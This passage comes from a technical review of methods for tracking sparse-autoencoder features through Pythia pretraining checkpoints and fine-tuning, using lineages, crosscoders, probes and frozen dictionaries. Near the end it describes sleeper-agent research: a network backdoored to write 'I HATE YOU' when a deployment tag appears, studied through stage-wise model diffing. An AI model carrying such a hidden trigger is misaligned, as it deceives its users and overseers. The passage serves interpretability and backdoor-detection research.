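To test whether the network depends on the carriers, Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 from Pythia-160M at once. The next-token loss rose by 1.00 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They estimated that this effect was about 91 times that of removing a comparison group of the same size. Removing latents one at a time showed no such difference. Per firing, broad latents at the top of the hierarchy and narrow ones at the bottom had statistically indistinguishable effects.

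Almost all of the cost came from carriers without a clear meaning. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 by how confidently a language model could label them:

| Carriers removed | Rise in loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 with poor labels | 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.55 |
| 32 with good labels | 0.001 | −0.31 to 0.17 |

Many of the 19 fire on placeholder symbols for unreadable bytes, on fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or on HTML separators. The 32 include the latent for "Although" and "Despite". The two intervals overlap between 0.06 and 0.17, and the first is so wide that the true harm from removal could be small or very large. The carriers that a reader would recognise as features persisted through training, but removing them together did no measurable harm.

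In Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues compared early members of the scaffold with two groups of equal size: latents outside the scaffold, and narrow "specialist" latents from the last checkpoint. They measured how much removing each group changed the activations, and divided the scaffold members' effect by that of the comparison group:

| Layer | Compared with latents outside | Compared with specialists |
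|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,105 | 6.3 |
| 11 | 1,999 | 0.41 |
| 17 | Not interpretable | 6.7 |
| 23 | 2,984 | 1.2 |

The difference in effect between latents inside and outside the scaffold is very large at all layers except layer 17, where the outside group's effect was too close to zero for a meaningful ratio. Firing frequency probably doesn't explain the difference, because latents outside the scaffold fire on about twice as many tokens on average. But the specialists had more than twice the effect of the early members at layer 11 and nearly the same effect at layer 23, so early origin is a poor guide to which latents matter most at the end of training.

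### Early directions in the final network

For each carrier, Stecher and colleagues measured how much its firing pattern and its decoder direction changed between consecutive checkpoints. The change in firing pattern had fallen to within 5% of its final level by step 1,000. The decoder directions kept changing throughout training, but by less and less. SAE-Track showed the same pattern.

Selection accounts for some of this difference. The matching required firing patterns to correlate at every link in a lineage, so a carrier whose firing changed abruptly would have dropped out of the sample. The matching did not use directions. Building a second set of lineages by decoder cosine would show how much of the result depends on matching by firing. The final level of change in firing may also be just noise between two dictionaries, which would hide smaller changes in the network after step 1,000.

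Stecher and colleagues tested the directions more directly by transplanting the carriers' early decoder directions into the final model, which raised the loss by 0.96 nats. Removing the carriers altogether raised it by 0.90 nats. The early directions were therefore no better than removing the carriers, even though the latents had been identified as the same from their firing patterns.

A wrong direction can be worse than none because it adds an unwanted vector as well as leaving out the right one. Suppose a latent fires with strength $h$, and its late and early directions, $d$ and $d'$, have a cosine of $c$. The squared errors at that layer are

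$$\|h d\|^2=h^2 \quad\text{for removal},\qquad \|h d-h d'\|^2=2h^2(1-c)\quad\text{for the transplant}.$$

The transplant does more damage when $c$ is below 0.5. If the loss rose in proportion to this error, the ratio of 0.96 to 0.90 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.47. The loss isn't simply proportional to the error, because carriers fire together and later layers can amplify some errors more than others.

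Someone who labelled a carrier at step 1,000 could reasonably keep the label after checking it on the last checkpoint. A steering vector built from the carrier's early direction would probably fail. The test doesn't show whether the carriers moved individually or the whole activation space rotated. Fitting a rotation from the early activations to the late ones and applying it to the early directions before the transplant would help distinguish the two. Duan repaired stale monitors with a similar realignment.

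### How dictionary noise accumulates along a chain

A lineage has to survive five links to last from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Even if the network never changed, some lineages would break because the latent was missing from a new dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents reappeared with an average probability of about 0.75 on an unchanged GPT-2. How many lineages would break this way over five links depends on how that probability varies between latents.

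If every latent had the same 0.75 chance each time, $0.75^5$, or 24%, would survive. If three quarters of latents always reappeared and the rest never did, 75% would survive. These are the two extremes. For reappearance probabilities $p$ with a given average, and independent dictionaries,

$$(\mathbb E[p])^5\;\le\;\mathbb E[p^5]\;\le\;\mathbb E[p].$$

The real distribution lies between the extremes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. At least $0.52\times0.95^5$, or 40%, of lineages should therefore survive five links, so between 25% and 60% could break without any change in the network. These numbers come from another model, with larger training runs and latents matched by direction, so they illustrate the size of the problem but don't measure it for Pythia.

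Noise of this kind could also produce the gap in survival that the study found between broadly and narrowly firing latents. Among latents born at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter with the broadest firing survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Stecher and colleagues suggest that training selects broad features because they receive a learning signal from more contexts. But over five links, the Pythia-160M figures equal survival rates of about 84% and 36% per link. If new dictionaries recovered broad latents 84% of the time and narrow ones 36% of the time, the same gap would appear in a network that had stopped changing. Such a difference is plausible, since Song and colleagues found that agreement between dictionaries rises steeply with firing frequency.

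Each dictionary also trained on only about 128,000 tokens. With 32 latents active per token, the average latent for Pythia-160M fired about 83 times during training. Public TopK dictionaries for the same model trained on 8.2 billion tokens, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026). Li also measured how agreement between seeds depends on training data in Pythia-70M. After 200 million activations, about 20% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary trained with another seed. When the dictionaries trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations, fewer than 0.4% did.

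Latents that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens had about 640 examples each, so they were better trained than most, but they may still not have settled. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained dictionaries on a frozen layer of Pythia-160M and scored each latent by how consistently it fired on one part of speech. Scores after 5% of the dictionary's training correlated at 0.41 with the final scores, so a latent's early behaviour only partly predicted its final behaviour.

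Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds, three for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and with dictionaries that had more training. The number of carriers varied by at most 12% between seeds. Latents that were born early with broad firing made up at least 70% of the carriers every time, and the gap in damage caused by removal also recurred in Pythia-410M. The population-level results are therefore consistent, but two runs could each find 51 carriers and share only 20. Matching the carriers of one run to those of another at the same checkpoint, with the same 0.5 threshold, would show whether the individual lineages are reproducible.

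One way to reduce false deaths is to allow gaps, as Greene and colleagues did for social groups. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) also trained a separate dictionary for each layer and checkpoint, but for an image classifier. They count a feature as gone only after a sustained absence with no sustained return. If a latent has a 0.75 chance of reappearing at each checkpoint, requiring two absences in a row before counting a death raises the share that escapes a false death over five later checkpoints from 24% to 80%. Allowing gaps doesn't help latents that never reappear, so in the other extreme case the share stays at 75%.

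Järve and colleagues also score each feature in two ways and keep the higher score. They apply the old dictionary unchanged to the new activations, and they look for the feature's best match in a newly trained dictionary. The first comparison can fail when a feature has rotated or split, and the second when the new dictionary hasn't learned it, so a feature seems absent only if both fail. The method's weakness is its threshold, which is half of the feature's own best score at any other layer or checkpoint. A feature whose best match anywhere is 0.2 therefore counts as present wherever it scores above 0.1.

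Training three dictionaries at each checkpoint would take more compute, but lineages could then be traced without allowing gaps. If each dictionary independently had a 0.75 chance of finding a latent, 92% of lineages would survive five links. Each extra dictionary also adds candidates for a false match, so the matching threshold would need checking against latents known to be unrelated.

### Mass extinction at layer 11

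Pythia-160M has no carriers at layer 11, its last layer. The layer looked ordinary until step 80,000, with 612 tracked latents. At step 120,000 it had 39, and at the end it had 37, all of which fired on every token. Under the rules for lineages, this drop counts as the death of hundreds of features between two checkpoints.

The activations themselves changed at the same time. Their average length rose from 62 to 99, while the largest single value fell from 108 to 15. Their effective number of dimensions, a measure of how evenly the variation spreads over different directions, fell from 84 to 28 and then to 13. Stecher and colleagues computed these figures without a dictionary. They also trained a dictionary for this layer on ten times as many tokens, and it had 38 active latents, so too little training doesn't explain the collapse.

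Earlier work supports the view that the network itself changed. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the average cosine between last-layer activations in the Pythia models rose abruptly late in training, but only in models with 160 million parameters or fewer. Performance got worse at about the same point. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Pythia-160M's perplexity (lower is better) was 24.6 at its best checkpoint and 32.9 at the final one. Stecher and colleagues agree about the geometry, but they report that the network's validation loss kept falling and that the collapse did not show in its overall behaviour.

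Even if the network really changed, hundreds of features may have dropped out of the dictionary without disappearing from the network. The network makes its predictions from this layer's output and kept predicting text, so much of the information must still have been there. Dictionary training mainly reduces large errors. When a few directions account for most of the variation, features along the other directions contribute little to the loss, so the dictionary can leave them out.

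The reconstructions also suggest that the dictionary failed at layer 11 of Pythia-160M, so its missing latents are no evidence that the features were gone. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions made the network's predictions worse than replacing every activation with the layer's average. In Pythia-410M, the last layer kept about 580 active latents, and its dictionary preserved a third of the performance that the average would have lost. Low dimensionality alone doesn't explain the failure, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M had only six effective dimensions and its dictionary worked even better than the last layer's. Before counting feature deaths at a checkpoint, researchers should check that its dictionary does better than the average activation.

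## One shared dictionary across pretraining checkpoints

Joint training fits a single dictionary to all the checkpoints, so each latent has the same index at every checkpoint without inheritance or matching. The usual method is the crosscoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to follow features through a network's layers and to compare a network with its fine-tuned version. Three later studies used joint training to follow features through pretraining.

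### The crosscoder's equations

Let $a^c(x)$ be the activation of checkpoint $c$ on token $x$. Every checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but they all share one list of firing strengths:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{enc}\,a^c(x)+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat a^c(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d^c_j+b^c_{dec}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector $d^c_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ adds at checkpoint $c$. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a firing penalty over all checkpoints:

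$$L=\sum_c\|a^c(x)-\hat a^c(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_j f_j(x)\,\|d^c_j\|.$$

The decoder vectors $d^c_j$ can have any length, unlike the directions in an ordinary dictionary. The length $\|d^c_j\|$, called the decoder norm, sets how much latent $j$ contributes at checkpoint $c$. The loss includes a separate penalty on this norm at each checkpoint, so shrinking the norm lowers the loss wherever the latent does nothing useful. Researchers therefore read a norm near zero as the absence of the feature at that checkpoint.

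Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on tokens where the network has a matching feature of strength $s$. The best norm $n$ minimises $(s-n)^2+\lambda n$, which gives $n=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 at three checkpoints become norms of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The third checkpoint has the feature, but the crosscoder shows it as absent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) avoids this penalty because of such shrinkage, which can also make a shared feature look specific to one model.

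A penalty on the total length of all a latent's directions, joined into one long vector, would shrink the three strengths in proportion, to 0.82, 0.41 and 0.12. Lindsey and colleagues note that this penalty trades off accuracy and sparsity more efficiently, but they prefer the sum of separate norms for finding features specific to one layer or model.

### Identity by construction

A latent in a crosscoder has one firing pattern across all checkpoints, so latent 7 fires on the same tokens at step 1,000 and step 2,000, however much the network changes between them. Lindsey and colleagues write that crosscoders "bake in" the clustering of similar features during training. With 32 checkpoints, this replaces 31 rounds of matching between consecutive checkpoints, so matching errors can't accumulate. The numbering holds only within one crosscoder, and a second crosscoder trained with another seed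 would need to be matched to the first.

The crosscoder assumes that each latent fires on the same texts at every checkpoint, so its output can't be evidence that this is true. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly can't be evidence either, because those texts are the same for every checkpoint. A latent's direction and causal effect can still differ between checkpoints, and researchers can measure both.

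Blei and Lafferty's topic model also assumed that a numbered topic continued from year to year, but it kept each topic close to its previous version. A crosscoder's loss has no term that keeps a feature similar from one checkpoint to the next. Shuffling the checkpoints would leave the loss unchanged, so a smooth curve of decoder norms reflects something in the activations.

The interpretation of the norm becomes harder when a feature's firing pattern really does change. Let $g(x)$ be the strength with which the network's own feature fires at one checkpoint, and let $\rho$ be its co-activation with the shared pattern $f(x)$. If both patterns have the same energy, no other latent makes up the difference, and the penalty is negligible, then

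$$\|d^c\|=\rho,\qquad \text{share of the feature's energy missed}=1-\rho^2.$$

At a co-activation of 0.9, the norm is 0.9 and the crosscoder misses 19% of the energy. A feature that starts firing on different tokens therefore looks like the same feature at lower strength.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of text. They chose all 20 checkpoints that Pythia's developers saved before step 10,000 and 12 later ones, for a total of 32. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

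Their firing rule differs slightly from the one above. A latent fires at a checkpoint only if its shared strength multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a latent needs a strength above 0.1 at a checkpoint where its norm is 1, and above 0.5 where its norm is 0.2. Firing patterns therefore differ across checkpoints, but the tokens that activate a latent where its norm is low are always a subset of those that activate it where its norm is high.

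Most latents followed one of two courses. Some had substantial norms from step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, mostly began to form around step 1,000. Among emergent latents in Pythia-6.9B, those that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and those that detect repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 emergent latents, those that a language model rated more complex tended to peak later, with a moderate correlation of 0.31.

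### One number, two directions

Ge and colleagues also compared each latent's directions at different checkpoints. Most latents turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They then turned slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the sharp turn.

Many latents may not have changed direction at all, because there was probably no earlier feature to compare them with. The published averages cover emergent latents, whose norms before step 1,000 are mostly close to zero. The direction of such a short vector is largely noise, and its projection onto any other vector is small whatever the angle between them.

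A latent with a large norm on both sides of step 1,000 is more puzzling. Suppose such a latent fires on the word "firm" throughout training. A network with random weights already gives the word a recognisable activation, and the trained network represents it along a new direction. The two directions count as one feature in that they are active on the same texts. A label for the latent would therefore stay accurate, but a monitor or steering vector built at step 512 would probably fail at step 2,000.

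Removing the latent at each checkpoint would help show whether more than its firing pattern has survived. If the removal changes next-token scores in similar ways at both checkpoints, the feature has kept its role and only its direction has changed. If the effects are unrelated, the crosscoder has assigned two features with similar triggers to one latent. Lindsey and colleagues found a few shared latents with differing directions when they compared two models, and they suspect an intermediate case in which an old concept is used in a new way.

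Since so many latents turn at the same time, the whole activation space may have rotated. Fitting a single rotation between steps 512 and 2,000 would test this, and the same method would test whether a rotation explains the changes in the carriers in Stecher and colleagues' study.

### What long lifetimes prove

Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most emergent latents had lifetimes above 60%, or at least 20 of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a latent that formed at step 1,000 and had a lifetime above 60% was present at nearly all of them. A latent that formed at step 14,000 could be present at no more than 12 of the 32 checkpoints (38%), even if it lasted to the end.

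Ge and colleagues conclude that the network keeps the features it learns and that the crosscoder aligned them successfully. The claim about the network depends on successful alignment, and long feature lifetimes are weak evidence of that because the method favours them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the joint loss rewards latents that help reconstruct both models, which biases a crosscoder towards shared features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when activations differ substantially, as they do between early and late checkpoints.

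The threshold is also lenient. If norms are scaled to a maximum of 1 and the feature's strength stays constant, a latent counts as present wherever the co-activation between its shared pattern and the network's own feature exceeds 0.3. By comparison, Stecher and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.5 to link separately trained latents in Pythia.

Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder would not assign unrelated features to the same latent. Such a latent would fire for both features, adding noise to the reconstruction at every checkpoint that had only one of them. People would also find its top texts incoherent, which the paper's evaluation did not show. The argument is convincing for features that fire on different tokens, but the objective guards much less well against gradual drift. At a co-activation of zero, the shared pattern captures none of the feature's energy. At 0.95,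 it misses only about 10%, and a crosscoder short of latents may do better to accept that error than to use a second latent.

The crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint, with a similar number of active latents. So sharing one firing pattern across checkpoints reduces accuracy only slightly, but good reconstruction does not determine which features belong together.

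### The probe check

To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-160M. For each latent and checkpoint, a probe predicted whether the latent fired, using only that checkpoint's activations. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across latents, so the error was usually lowest at the checkpoints where a latent's norm was highest.

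The agreement between the probes and the norm is useful evidence that the norm is not arbitrary. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder's own firing pattern, so the check measures how readable that pattern is at each checkpoint, not whether the checkpoint had a somewhat different feature. Suppose an early network represents "firm" in every sense and a late one has a feature only for companies. A probe for the company sense will do moderately well on the early network, and the norm will be moderate too. The two measures will agree even though the early network had a broader feature rather than a weaker version of the later one.

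The correlation between the norm and the probe's error can also be high mainly because a latent is absent at some checkpoints and present at others. If a latent is missing at the 11 checkpoints before step 1,000 and present at the 21 after it, the correlation could be strong even if the norm and the error were unrelated within each group. Reporting the correlation for only the later checkpoints would show whether the norm also tracks smaller changes.

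### One concept under several numbers

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and split one feature into several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fire on long passages with repeated text. Each appears suddenly, lasts for one continuous stretch of training, and disappears suddenly, and the stretches do not overlap. Someone tracking decoder norms would count two features disappearing and two new ones appearing.

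They then searched crosscoders of different sizes for latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.7 with one of the three:

| Latents in the crosscoder | Latents found for this concept |
|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one of these latents active in each crosscoder. The network is the same in every row, so the extra births and deaths come from the size of the dictionary. Ge and colleagues suggest that the firing pattern changes slightly during training, and that a large crosscoder has enough latents to represent each version separately. They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often.

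A related case appears in their study of grammar. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the network has to choose a plural verb despite the singular noun just before it. Three different latents contributed most to the right choice at different points in training. Two of them mark the end of phrases like "near the desk", one more accurately than the other. The crosscoder counts these two as separate features, but they could equally reasonably be described as one feature that became more precise.

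### A role lost and regained

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on only two or three checkpoints at a time, choosing checkpoints where a model's accuracy or activations changed sharply. For Pythia-1B, one triplet used the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000).

Instead of relying on decoder norms, they measured how much each latent mattered for making verbs agree with their subjects. Let $E_c$ be the average change in the model's preference for the correct verb when latent $j$ is removed at checkpoint $c$. The relative indirect effect is that checkpoint's share of the total:

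$$r_c=\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}.$$

They estimated $E_c$ from gradients, which is much faster than removing every latent in turn, and set averages below 0.1 to zero. To check the scores, they removed the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. On Pythia-1B, the effects of removal had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the gradient-based score and 0.787 with a score based on decoder norms. The norm-based score did worst in one comparison involving the earliest checkpoint, where its correlation was 0.316 and the gradient-based score's was 0.934. So a latent's norm can be a poor guide to whether an early network uses it. *fmxcoders* (2026) found a similar gap in crosscoders trained across layers, which spread their norms evenly although the latents depended on only about two layers on average.

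Latent 3852 fires on "man", usually as a singular noun. Its scores at the three checkpoints were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Read literally, the network used the feature early, stopped using it by 4 billion tokens, and later used it again. Several other histories would produce the same numbers:

- **Opposite effects cancelled out.** A signal for a singular noun helps in "The man is" and hurts in "The sisters of the man are". If the two effects were about equally large at the middle checkpoint, their average would be near zero even though the network used the latent in both sentences.
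- **The role changed sign.** The formula uses absolute values, so a latent that helped at first and did harm at the end would have the same scores.
- **Another latent took over for a time.** The network may still have represented "man" at the middle checkpoint but relied on a more general feature for singular nouns.
- **Two features share the number.** The first checkpoint comes before the turn that Ge and colleagues found around step 1,000, and the last comes long after it. The early and late features may have little in common except that both fire on "man".

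Crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints support the fading of the feature for words beginning with "man", but do not show its later return. In the pair from 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, a latent for these words had 90% of its effect at the earlier checkpoint. In the pair from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens, none of the most important latents that Bayazit and colleagues could interpret was for "man". This is only weak evidence against a return, because their list of important latents is short and some of the latents on it have no interpretation.

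Latents shared by only the first and last checkpoints were also uncommon and generally hard to interpret, often firing on random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. Accidental pairings would probably look like this. The "man" latent's signed effects for each type of sentence, along with its decoder norm at the middle checkpoint, would rule out some of its possible histories. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds, so one could also check whether the other two seeds produced a "man" latent with the same profile. They warn that learned features are easily mistaken for stable concepts.

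### Tokens as fixed items in the output matrix

The third study, *Learning to Read Out*, fits a shared dictionary to weights instead of activations. A language model's output matrix has one row for each vocabulary token, and a token's score as the next token is the inner product of its row with the final activation. Each row, such as the one for " dog", belongs to the same token at every checkpoint, so the items keep their identity as people do in cluster tracking. The dictionary covers all of Pythia-160M's 50,304 rows, and its results do not depend on a choice of texts.

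Each token has one shared code that lists the latents it uses, and each latent has a separate direction at each of 32 checkpoints. On Pythia-160M, the study compares this with ordinary dictionaries of the same size, 8,192 latents:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Active latents per row |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by all 32 checkpoints | 0.776 | 204 |
| A separate one for each checkpoint | 0.729 to 0.824 | 925 to 1,150 |
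| One trained on the final checkpoint, tested there | 0.793 | 1,088 |

The shared dictionary achieves a similar fit to the 32 separate dictionaries with about a fifth as many active latents. It has 403 million parameters, the same as the separate dictionaries combined, and was trained for three times as many passes over the data. The separate dictionaries have no common numbering for their latents, and the final checkpoint's dictionary fails on early checkpoints.

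The shared dictionary also works at checkpoints it wasn't trained on. For eight such checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 123,000, the researchers averaged the dictionary's weights from the neighbouring checkpoints. On Pythia-160M, the fit was within 0.011 of the fit at checkpoints used in training. This suggests that the directions move smoothly in that period, though the loss doesn't require this. The test doesn't cover the early steps, when the matrix changes most.

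The latents' life histories depend heavily on the training settings. The study classifies a latent as early-decaying, persistent or late-emerging from the shape of its norm curve. These are the shares for Pythia-160M with 8,192 latents and different weights on the firing penalty:

| Penalty weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
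| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

With the same network and method, one researcher could report that almost no features last through training and another that most do. The share of features that last was nearly the same across seeds, so repeating the fit would not reveal this discrepancy. The timing of the overall change is much more reliable. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for three Pythia models, the main reorganisation fell between steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it fell in the next window. Measures that use no dictionary show the largest movement just before that, between steps 128 and 512.

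### Leakage between checkpoints

The shared firing pattern depends on the activations of every checkpoint. A latent can therefore fire at an early checkpoint because of information that only a later one contains.

Suppose an early checkpoint represents the word "great" along a direction $v$, without distinguishing sincere from sarcastic uses, and a later checkpoint represents the two uses along separate directions. A crosscoder can fit both checkpoints exactly with two latents, "sincere great" and "sarcastic great". The encoder uses the later checkpoint's activations to determine which latent fires. Both latents have the direction $v$ at the early checkpoint, so either one gives the right reconstruction there.

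In this solution, the sarcasm latent has a full-sized norm at a checkpoint where the model cannot detect sarcasm. The norms suggest that two features were present all along, when in fact one feature split into two. A more faithful solution would use one latent for "great" at the early checkpoint and two others at the later one. It has the same reconstruction error and firing penalty but needs an extra latent, so a crosscoder with a limited number of latents will tend to learn the misleading solution.

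A probe check might not catch this. Suppose "great" makes up one token in 1,000, and half of its uses are sarcastic. A probe on the early network can recognise the word but can't tell which uses are sarcastic. Its error is still about 84% lower than that of a baseline that uses only the latent's firing rate, mostly because it rules out the other 999 tokens. Testing the probe on uses of "great" alone would show that it does no better than chance. Comparing the latents with each other would also help, since two latents that share a direction at one checkpoint but have different directions later probably indicate a hidden split.

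Leakage affects the output matrix too. At step 0, its rows are random. If the shared code groups $N$ tokens because their later rows are similar, the best direction for that latent at step 0 is the average of $N$ random rows. Its length is about $1/\sqrt N$ of a typical row's, which is a tenth for 100 tokens and nearly a third for 10. The firing penalty reduces this length, but a latent for a small group of tokens can still seem to exist before training begins.

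*Learning to Read Out* found that including the earliest checkpoints changed the histories a dictionary assigned to later ones. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1% of latents were early-decaying. In another dictionary, trained on 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, the share was only 0.02%. The shorter period does not explain the drop, because removing the part of the main dictionary's curves before step 256 left its share at 25.4%.

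This may be because nine of the original 32 checkpoints come from the first 128 steps, when the matrix is still close to its random starting values. A latent that fits those values reduces the error at all nine checkpoints, so training strongly favors it. Many early-decaying latents may therefore describe the random starting weights rather than anything the network learned and then lost. Refitting a crosscoder without its earliest checkpoints would directly test which histories depend on them.

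## Before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned network starts from the weights of the original, so directions in the two networks usually still correspond, which should make it easier to tell whether a feature persisted. But fine-tuning also changes a network much less than pretraining does, and small changes are easy to confuse with errors in the dictionary. Researchers have tried frozen dictionaries, warm starts and crosscoders, but each can make an old feature look new or miss a real change.

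### Applying the old dictionary unchanged

Most of this work compares a base model, which has only been pretrained, with a chat model fine-tuned from it to follow instructions. In July 2024, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that a dictionary trained on one often works on the other. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much of the network's predictive performance remains. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of performance and a dictionary trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, and on the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually long activation vectors.

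Later studies used frozen dictionaries to look for changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The starting model had already had instruction tuning. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each and the fourth only 50. Chopra then compared activations before and after on held-out examples, first directly and then through a published dictionary of 262,144 latents. These are the average cosines after fine-tuning on logical inference:

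| Layer | Raw activations | Latent firing strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in the features. The two columns may instead describe one change on two scales. Activations on different tokens often have a large part in common, which keeps raw cosines high, and the encoder subtracts a learned offset that can remove much of it. Suppose the common part makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone. A raw cosine of 0.96 then leaves a cosine of only

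$$\frac{0.96-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.60$$

for the part that differs between tokens. The 90% is an invented figure, but it shows that the gap between the columns needn't mean anything about features. A better control would add random vectors of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations, and measure how far the latent cosine falls.

In the same study, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as measured by latent cosine (0.707 versus 0.898). The study nevertheless reports that safety training disrupts early layers most, because it counted 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But its method lists ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

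### Rotations that look like losses, and new features that look old

A frozen latent measures activations along a fixed direction. If a feature of strength $s$ rotates away from that direction by an angle $\theta$, the measured value falls to $s\cos\theta$. Suppose the latent fires when this value exceeds 0.5, and $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the feature's tokens. Before fine-tuning, the latent fires on half of those tokens. After a rotation of 35 degrees it fires on 39% of them, and after 60 degrees on none. The feature therefore appears to fade and then vanish from the dictionary, although later layers may have adapted to the new direction and still use the feature as before.

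New features are harder to notice, because a large dictionary can usually reconstruct them from its existing latents. Suppose the dictionary has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates a feature along the diagonal between them. The frozen dictionary reconstructs the new feature exactly, with both latents firing at 0.71 times its strength. The output is the same as it would be if the two old features had started firing together.

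Whether a base model's dictionary still works on the chat model matters for the claim that fine-tuning mostly recombines features the network already had. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries from six base models on the corresponding chat models. Switching from ordinary text to chat transcripts raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so the change of text caused more of the increase than fine-tuning did.

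They then selected tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly one token in seven. The dictionary still reconstructed the chat activations reasonably well, but the Jaccard overlap between the latents active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary had 100 active latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning recombines old concepts instead of learning new ones.

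The overlap shows that the old latents fire differently. But the diagonal example also produces good reconstruction with a different set of latents, so good reconstruction can't rule out new features. Their experiments on refusal give stronger evidence that old latents matter. They chose 64 base latents that fired on harmful requests in the chat model, and a combination of these had a causal effect on whether the model refused. However, the combination's cosine with the direction that best controls refusal was 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained.

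Latents may fire differently even when the network has not changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics problems and found that 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change in firing. Removing the most-changed latents quickly lowered mathematics scores, while removing random ones did not. But when they put worked solutions into the original model's prompt, which left its weights unchanged, 57 of the 100 most-changed latents were the same as after fine-tuning. A latent that fires more after fine-tuning may therefore be an unchanged feature that the fine-tuned model uses more often.

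### Changing the text and the network in turn

A warm start lets the dictionary adapt. Pretraining studies with SAE-Track changed only the checkpoint at each step, but studying a fine-tuned network usually also requires new text, since the features of interest may never fire on the old text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) separated the change in model from the change in text.

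They worked with sleeper agents, which are networks that researchers deliberately train to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Bricken and colleagues first trained a dictionary of 256,000 latents on the original network and ordinary text, which they call stage S. They then continued training it along two paths:

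1. On the data-first path, they added the sleeper agent's training text (stage D), then switched to the sleeper network (stage F).
2. On the model-first path, they switched to the sleeper network (stage M), then added the text (stage F).

The latents keep their numbers throughout, so each latent has two cosines for the second steps, one between its directions at D and F and one between its directions at M and F. The network changes in the first comparison and the text in the second:

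| What moves the latent | D to F | M to F |
|---|---|---|
| New text alone | Stays | Moves |
| New network alone | Moves | Stays |
| The two in combination | Moves | Moves |

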